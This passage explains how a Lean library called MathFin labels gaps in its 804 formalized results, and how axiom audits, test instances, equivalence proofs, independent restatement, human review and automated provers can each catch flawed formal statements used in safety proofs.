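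### How MathFin records its gaps

MathFin deals with this problem by labelling its results. It lists 804 results from the literature and records for each one whether the Lean proof is complete and what it leaves out. Reservoir gives the totals:

| Status | Results | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Proved in full | 766 | The Lean theorem covers the recorded result |
| Restated | 18 | The entry repeats a lemma from Mathlib or BrownianMotion |
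| Reduced, conclusion assumed | 11 | The hypotheses include the textbook's conclusion |
| Reduced, key step assumed | 3 | The proof starts from an unproved theorem or identity |
| Reduced, special case | 6 | The Lean theorem covers only part of the result |

(The page's introduction mentions 19 reduced results, but only 20 brings the total to 804.)

The 11 results with assumed conclusions matter most for safety proofs. They include the two-dimensional Itô formula, five theorems on Markov chains, and the reflection principle, by which a Brownian motion is twice as likely to cross a limit by time T as to be above it at time T. MathFin's version of the reflection principle takes as input a record that already contains this fact and returns it, and the Lean kernel accepts the proof because the fact follows from itself.

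A prover that uses this theorem in a safety proof must either prove the reflection principle to supply the record or leave the principle as a hypothesis of the final theorem, where a reviewer can see it. Such a gap therefore cannot make a safety theorem false. Without the label, though, it could mislead someone who searches the library by name into planning a project around a theorem that the library does not really contain.

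The labels depend on judgement. MathFin's software checks each entry's Lean code against the library and detects later changes, but no program can establish that the label "proved in full" is correct.

### What each check can catch

The simplest check is an axiom audit, in which Lean lists every axiom that a proof depends on, including the one that `sorry` introduces. MathFin's build fails if any library theorem cited in its 804 entries depends on an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones, which keeps out the BrownianMotion package's unfinished proofs. `reactor_stable` would pass an audit because its proof is complete. Theorems with contradictory hypotheses or assumed conclusions would also pass, because Lean treats hypotheses as part of the statement and not as axioms.

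MathFin's proofs are also rechecked every month, independently of the part of Lean that turns source code into proof terms. This can catch software faults and tampering, but not mistaken definitions.

Test instances are more useful for checking definitions. Doll and Shames prove that ẋ = −rx is stable at the origin for r ≥ 0, partly to see whether their definitions are convenient to use. The faulty definition above makes every system stable, so it would pass this test but fail one that requires proving that ẋ = x is not stable. A definition therefore needs at least one example that satisfies it and one that does not. Hypotheses can be tested by constructing an object that satisfies all of them at once. Trying this with the tank's revised disturbance would reveal the contradiction.

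Proving that a definition is equivalent to another one for all systems is a stronger check than testing, which covers only the cases someone thought of. If one of the two definitions were wrong, the proof would fail. Doll and Shames define stability with filters and prove in Lean that, for a point in a metric space, this definition agrees with the usual ε-δ one. They prove a similar result for compact sets.

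Two definitions can be proved equivalent even if they share an error. The filter definition of stability requires the set S′ of starting states to belong to the filter. Without that requirement, S′ could be the empty set and every system would be stable. The ε-δ definition without δ > 0 is also always true, so the two faulty definitions are provably equivalent. A model that writes both definitions might well make the same omission twice, so a different person or model should write the second one.

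Independent restatement applies the same idea to whole theorems. One file, the challenge, states the theorem using only Mathlib's definitions. Another file proves it using the larger library. A program called comparator then checks that the two statements match and that the proof uses only the standard axioms. A reader can therefore learn what the theorem says from the challenge file alone, without reading the library's own definitions. Lean's public leaderboard for formalization uses comparator to check submitted solutions.

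MathFin does this for one theorem, about measures of financial risk. Its challenge file also states that at least one object satisfies the theorem's hypothesis, and the second file proves both statements. The method would be harder to apply to a claim about Brownian motion with continuous paths, because Mathlib currently lacks that definition and the challenge file would have to include its own. Restating the theorem also cannot expose an error in the engineer's original specification, since both files would follow it.

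Only people can compare a formal statement with what an engineer wants. For TaoBench, three reviewers graded 70 translations each, including 30 that all three graded, and their agreement was high (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect). They may still have missed errors, and they were comparing short exercises with a known original, whereas a specification for a power grid may have no authoritative original.

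Automated provers can help reviewers find mistakes in formal statements. M2F solved 96 of the 100 problems in FATE-H, an algebra benchmark, and its failure on one of the other four led experts to a mistake that made the formal statement unprovable. GPT-5.2 Pro and other models had read the statement without detecting the mistake. For a safety theorem, an engineer could use a prover to try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, to prove that a plainly dangerous system is safe, and to prove the theorem without one of its hypotheses. If the prover succeeds at either of the first two, something is wrong with the formalization. Success at the third may mean only that the hypothesis was unnecessary, but the engineer should find out why before relying on the theorem.
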